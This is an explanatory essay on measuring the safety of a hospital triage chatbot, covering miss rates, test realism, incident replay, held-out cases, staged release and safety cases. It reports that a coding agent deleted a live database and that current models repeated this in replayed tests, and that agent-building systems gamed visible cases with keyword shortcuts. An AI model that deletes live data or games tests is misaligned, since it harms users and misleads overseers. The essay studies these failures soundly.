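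The hospital can check which unknown matters more by varying one at a time and holding the other at its middle value. Varying the miss rate gives results from 0.1 to 1.7 people a month, and varying the chance of harm gives results from 0.1 to 2.4. The two contribute almost equally to the uncertainty, but more testing would narrow only the miss rate. If the hospital ran 5,000 cases and found 30 misses, it would expect 8 to 17 misses a month instead of 2 to 35, but it would learn nothing more about what happens to missed patients. Following up those patients would be a better use of the next month's budget.

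The guess of 1% to 20% may also be too low. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* reports that doctors who reviewed 2,057 consultations in English general practices found 89 missed chances to make a diagnosis, and judged that 37% of these led to moderate or severe avoidable harm. A widely reported American estimate is similar: of 7.4 million people misdiagnosed in emergency departments, 2.6 million suffered an adverse event. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* points out that the American estimate extrapolates from four small studies outside the United States. Neither figure applies directly to a chatbot, because a patient it told to wait may get worse and call an ambulance. But if 37% of misses caused harm, the high estimate would be 13 people a month.

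#### Is 0.6% believable?

The confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which 500 cases the testers drew. Relying on it means assuming that the cases resemble real conversations and that the graders scored them sensibly. Published tests of health chatbots show how much the results depend on these assumptions.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that in 52% of emergencies, OpenAI's health product recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. The figure comes from 64 responses to variations on only four written cases, which covered asthma and a complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. On four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, the product missed none in 128 responses.

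In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic versions of the same four cases to six other models. The models missed 17% when they followed the original exam-style instructions, 50% when they answered a patient-style message freely, and 21% when they answered that message with a single letter. Every miss in the free answers was a recommendation to see a doctor the same day, which the graders counted as "within 24–48 hours". A hospital therefore has to decide before the test whether that recommendation counts as a miss.

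Newer models do better, but not as well as the imagined chatbot. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency of 8% of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. If the hospital's chatbot missed 8% in real use, it would miss 160 urgent patients a month. An unrealistic test could therefore add more error to the forecast than either unknown in the table.

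#### The service it would replace

Suppose the chatbot would replace a telephone line. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on such a service. It matched 98,946 calls to England's NHS 111 line with hospital records. Of the callers whom emergency staff later rated as needing very urgent or immediate care, 16.4% had been told by a phone clinician that they could wait more than six hours.

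The 16.4% for callers and the 0.6% for the chatbot's test cases aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the chatbot is 27 times as safe. Some callers will have got worse after a reasonable decision, which can't happen with test cases. Test cases also usually describe the symptoms more clearly than a frightened caller does. The study of callers can't count patients who took the advice and stayed at home. Other estimates vary widely. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites a review in which telephone triage was safe for 89% of patients with high urgency, but for only 46% in high-risk groups.

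There is even less evidence for AI. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found four prospective studies of such tools with real patients. All four tested older, rule-based software, and none measured harm directly.

The hospital could get a fairer comparison by having its nurses and the chatbot assess the same recorded calls. Suppose the nurses miss 60 of 2,000 urgent calls and the chatbot misses 12. If a miss is equally likely to cause harm in either service, the chatbot is safer, and the hospital doesn't need to know how likely that harm is. The chatbot would be more harmful only if its misses were more than five times as likely to cause harm, for instance because a nurse tells callers to ring back if they feel worse and the chatbot doesn't. The chance that a miss causes harm is therefore what the hospital most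 needs to know to predict the number of injuries, but it matters much less for choosing between the two services.

A chatbot can also avoid misses by sending everyone to hospital. If it sent 5% of the 198,000 non-urgent users there, the emergency department would get 9,900 unnecessary visits a month, and urgent patients would wait longer.

### Turning incidents into tests

Incident records can also improve the tests. Suppose that after a small launch, a parent types that a toddler is "floppy and hot, wont drink", and the chatbot suggests seeing a doctor in the morning. The child turns out to have sepsis.

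The hospital should first ask whether its 500 test cases would have caught this failure. If none of them involves a feverish toddler, the test has a gap. If several do and the chatbot passed them all, the cases were probably tidier than real ones, or the grader was too lenient. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes doing this check across a whole field by comparing the kinds of failure in recorded incidents with those an evaluation covers. For example, one well-known agent test covers harmful requests but not failures that happen without an attacker.

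Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on safeguards in *RealHarm*. They collected 68 reported conversations in which a chatbot had behaved badly, wrote a corrected version of each, and ran both sets through ten filters that companies use on chatbot conversations. Seven of the ten caught half or fewer of the bad conversations. The one that caught the most, 76%, also flagged 40% of the corrected ones. The sample is small and the filters date from early 2025, but any operator could copy the method.

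The next step is to turn the failure into a test that gives stable results. Rerunning the conversation isn't enough, since the model may answer correctly the second time by luck. *Chronicle* (2026) makes this point about agents, which also depend on websites and files that change. It proposes replaying most of the recorded session and rerunning only the part being tested.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) have combined incident records and evaluations most fully. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, they rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents as offline tests, each usually paired with a control that removes only the suspected cause. In one incident, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database. The rebuilt version contains software tests connected to the live database, while in the control the same tests use a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half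 of the runs but lost no data in the 15 control runs. Across all the incidents, each of the five current models tested repeated the original harm in 18% to 33% of runs where the suspected cause was present, but in no more than 1% of control runs.

The controls make this strong evidence about causes. They don't measure how often real users connect their tests to a live database, so the 18% to 33% is a failure rate in dangerous situations, not in ordinary use. The reported 89% reproduction rate also covers more than the main runs, in which at least one of the five models repeated the harm in 57 of 108 cases. The rest came from trying older or weaker models and from revising the tests. For example, a cryptocurrency transfer of $441,000 recurred only with a small older model, so that incident may be of little use in judging a product launched today.

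Software can help people judge which past incidents still matter for a new product. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) ranks incidents by relevance, using features such as the type of user and the setting. Another AI model rated its rankings above a simpler system's in 86% of comparisons. This is weak evidence, because nobody checked whether the recommended incidents helped anyone prevent harm.

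For the sepsis case, the hospital might write 40 new cases with different ages, symptoms and spellings, along with 40 controls in which the child has an ordinary cold. The controls would show whether a fix simply sends every feverish child to hospital.

#### Keeping cases back

The hospital should give the developer only some of these cases and keep the rest secret, because gains on visible cases may not carry over to hidden ones. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested AI systems that build other agents. When these systems chose the best version of an agent using cases they could see, its score rose by 13.1 points on those cases but by only 1.8 on hidden cases from the same pool. Two of the systems raised their scores on one benchmark by using keywords to sort tasks into categories they had seen, but did worse on the hidden tasks.

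Simple rewordings of one case shouldn't appear on both sides of the split, since a chatbot tuned to one version will probably pass the others. The hospital should also keep the new cases out of the 500 it uses to estimate the miss rate. Those 500 are meant to resemble ordinary urgent conversations, so adding 40 cases picked because the chatbot failed on something similar would make the estimate too high.

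Srivastava proposes that an organisation close an incident only after changing its evaluation in at least one way. For serious harm, someone outside the team that made the fix would also have to verify the fix.

### Staged release as measurement

An operator can design a staged release to measure what a test can't. Suppose the hospital will accept a miss rate of at most 0.2%. The test result of 3 misses in 500 is inconclusive because its interval includes rates above and below that limit. Srivastava classifies such a claim as "unresolved" and insists that unresolved doesn't mean safe.

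By the rule of three, the hospital needs about 1,500 audited urgent cases without a miss:

| | A tenth of traffic | All traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases a month | 200 | 2,000 |
| Time to reach 1,500 | Over seven months | About three weeks |
| Urgent patients advised while a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks | About 90 | About 900 |

The slow release exposes just as many urgent patients as a faster one before it produces an answer. Its advantage is that fewer people encounter a fault before somebody notices it and stops the service.

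A staged release also finds problems much faster than it rules them out. If the true miss rate is 0.6%, the slow release has a 70% chance of producing a miss in its first month. But a chatbot with a true rate of 0.1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing a trial of 1,500 cases with no misses allowed. To reject fewer good chatbots, an operator can plan for about 3,150 cases and allow two misses, which raises that chatbot's chance of passing to 39%. The operator has to choose the plan beforehand. If it extends the trial each time a miss would make the chatbot fail, passing no longer shows that the miss rate is below the limit.

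The audit is the hard part because urgent patients make up only 1% of conversations, and the most important ones to find are those the chatbot failed to recognise. Reviewing only the conversations it marked as urgent would miss them. Clinicians could read a random sample of the others, or the hospital could link conversations to hospital admissions in the following day, as Sexton and colleagues did with telephone calls. Linking also doesn't depend on anyone suspecting that the chatbot made a mistake.

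Before any patient relies on the chatbot, the hospital can run it silently alongside the nurses. The nurses give the advice, and the hospital afterwards compares the chatbot's answers with theirs. This measures the chatbot's misses on real calls without putting callers at risk, though it can't show how people would respond to the chatbot itself.

A new model restarts the count of audited cases, but not every earlier result has to be thrown out. Srivastava proposes that every piece of evidence list the components it depends on. Changing the model then invalidates only the results that depend on the model, and a small wording change may not invalidate any.

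### When is it right to learn from users?

A staged release is an experiment on the people who use the product. In a drug trial, patients give consent, a committee reviews the plan, and someone independent can stop the trial. Chatbot users have usually only accepted terms of service. In an emergency such as a heart attack, a person can't properly consider whether to take part in a pilot.

The best defence of staged release is that the alternatives also put people at risk. A full launch without measurement puts more users at risk and produces less evidence, and keeping the old phone line exposes callers to its mistakes. This defence holds only if the operator measures the results, stops when it said it would, and tells people that the service is on trial and how to reach a nurse. The risk should also fall on the people who stand to benefit. It would be unfair to test the chatbot in a poor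 district with no other service and then use the results to improve a product for richer ones. None of the four studies that Alamoudi and colleagues found checked whether the software was less accurate for any social group, so a pilot could hurt one group without anyone noticing.

Some harms are too severe to learn about from incidents after release. Medicine accepts trials in which a patient may die because the number of patients is limited, the alternatives are also dangerous, and the organisers can stop after a death. None of these conditions holds if a model helps someone release a pathogen. The first incident would already be a catastrophe, and even if only 1% of users had access to the model, they might include the one person who wants to cause it. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a faulty update gives every user the same lethal advice overnight. For these harms, developers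 need evidence that safeguards work before anyone is exposed to the danger, for example from attacking the safeguards in a closed setting.

### Safety cases

Developers have neither a harm rate nor a clean pilot for such risks, so they need another way to combine their evidence. One candidate is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and others have since adopted it.

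*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a common notation with three parts, claims, arguments and evidence. The writer breaks a broad claim into narrower ones, or replaces it with one that is easier to check, until evidence can support each directly. The notation also has a place for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the case. For the hospital's chatbot, a small piece of a safety case might look like this:

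| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot misses no more urgent patients than the phone line does |
| Argument | It missed fewer when both assessed the same calls, and those calls resemble future ones |
| Evidence | Results from 2,000 recorded urgent calls |
| Rebutting defeater, against the claim | Hospital records show more missed emergencies since the pilot began |
| Undermining defeater, against the evidence | The graders knew which answers came from the chatbot |
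| Undercutting defeater, against the inference | People describe symptoms differently when they type |

Incident records are a good source of defeaters. The sepsis case would undercut any argument that relied on the original 500 test cases, even though a single miss doesn't contradict a claim about rates.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example case for an AI agent at a company it calls RobotCorp. It adapts an earlier case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model could not cause serious harm because it lacked precursor abilities such as stealth. The new version relies more on the company's oversight of the agent, so some doubts that would have defeated the earlier argument matter less.

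The paper also lists its defeaters, or reasons to doubt its case, in a table and leaves some of them open. One is that employees may change how they work after using the agent for a long time, in ways nobody can foresee. According to the table, more evidence or better arguments can't resolve this. The paper treats open defeaters as pointers to further work, not as signs that the case will fail. That is reasonable for a draft, but someone still has to decide how many open defeaters are too many, because the notation doesn't set a limit.

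The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the product approved, so they look for evidence that it is safe. A long, orderly document can also make thin evidence look thorough. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

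A partial remedy is to pay someone outside the project to find defeaters. Srivastava grades evidence by how independent its producer is, from the team that built the system to an outside party with no commercial stake. But Srivastava warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests behind it were poor.

### Who has to prove what?

The evidence is often too weak to show whether a system is safe or dangerous. The deployment decision then depends on who has the burden of proof.

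Ramaswamy and colleagues want developers to provide evidence of safety. They argue that AI products which guide urgent medical decisions "should not be deployed on trust alone" and may need safety testing before sale, as medical devices do. There are good reasons to make this the developer's responsibility. The developer has the data, can run the tests most cheaply and profits from the sale, while patients bear most of the harm. A developer that can launch without evidence also has little reason to produce any.

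The opposing argument is that delay also harms people, though the victims are harder to identify. Requiring proof of perfect safety would block every product, including those that would save lives. Existing services rarely had to meet that standard. Sexton and colleagues found that, on a phone line that is still open, the odds of underrating a patient who was later admitted to hospital varied about 16-fold between most of the clinicians.

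The hospital can roughly estimate what it could gain or lose from a full launch. Suppose again that the nurses miss 60 urgent patients a month. If the test was right, the chatbot would miss 12 a month, 48 fewer than the nurses. If the test was badly misleading, the chatbot might miss 200, which is 140 more than the nurses. A full launch would then reduce the expected number of misses if the chance that the test was badly misleading is below about one in four.

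If the hospital starts with a tenth of traffic, a bad chatbot causes 14 extra misses in the first month instead of 140, and an audit that found 20 misses among 200 urgent patients would end the trial. If the chatbot is good, the limited launch results in 43 misses that month that a full launch would have prevented. Someone who favours precaution may accept those misses because they consider a harm that the hospital introduces worse than one it fails to prevent. Better data won't settle disagreement over that view, because the disagreement is moral.

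Much of the practical dispute disappears once the two sides agree on what the developer must prove. Regulators can reasonably require the developer of a health chatbot to show that, for each major group of patients, it is no worse than the phone line it replaces. Requiring proof that the chatbot is harmless could keep the phone line in use even if it makes more mistakes. When the possible harm is catastrophic and no existing service carries a similar risk, this comparison can't justify deployment, and the developer should have to show that there is a tested barrier against that harm.

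Developers should also have to keep collecting evidence after launch. Srivastava proposes that every approval expire, within 90 days for the most dangerous uses with weak controls or outdated evidence. A developer that stopped collecting evidence would then lose its approval even if no one had proved harm.
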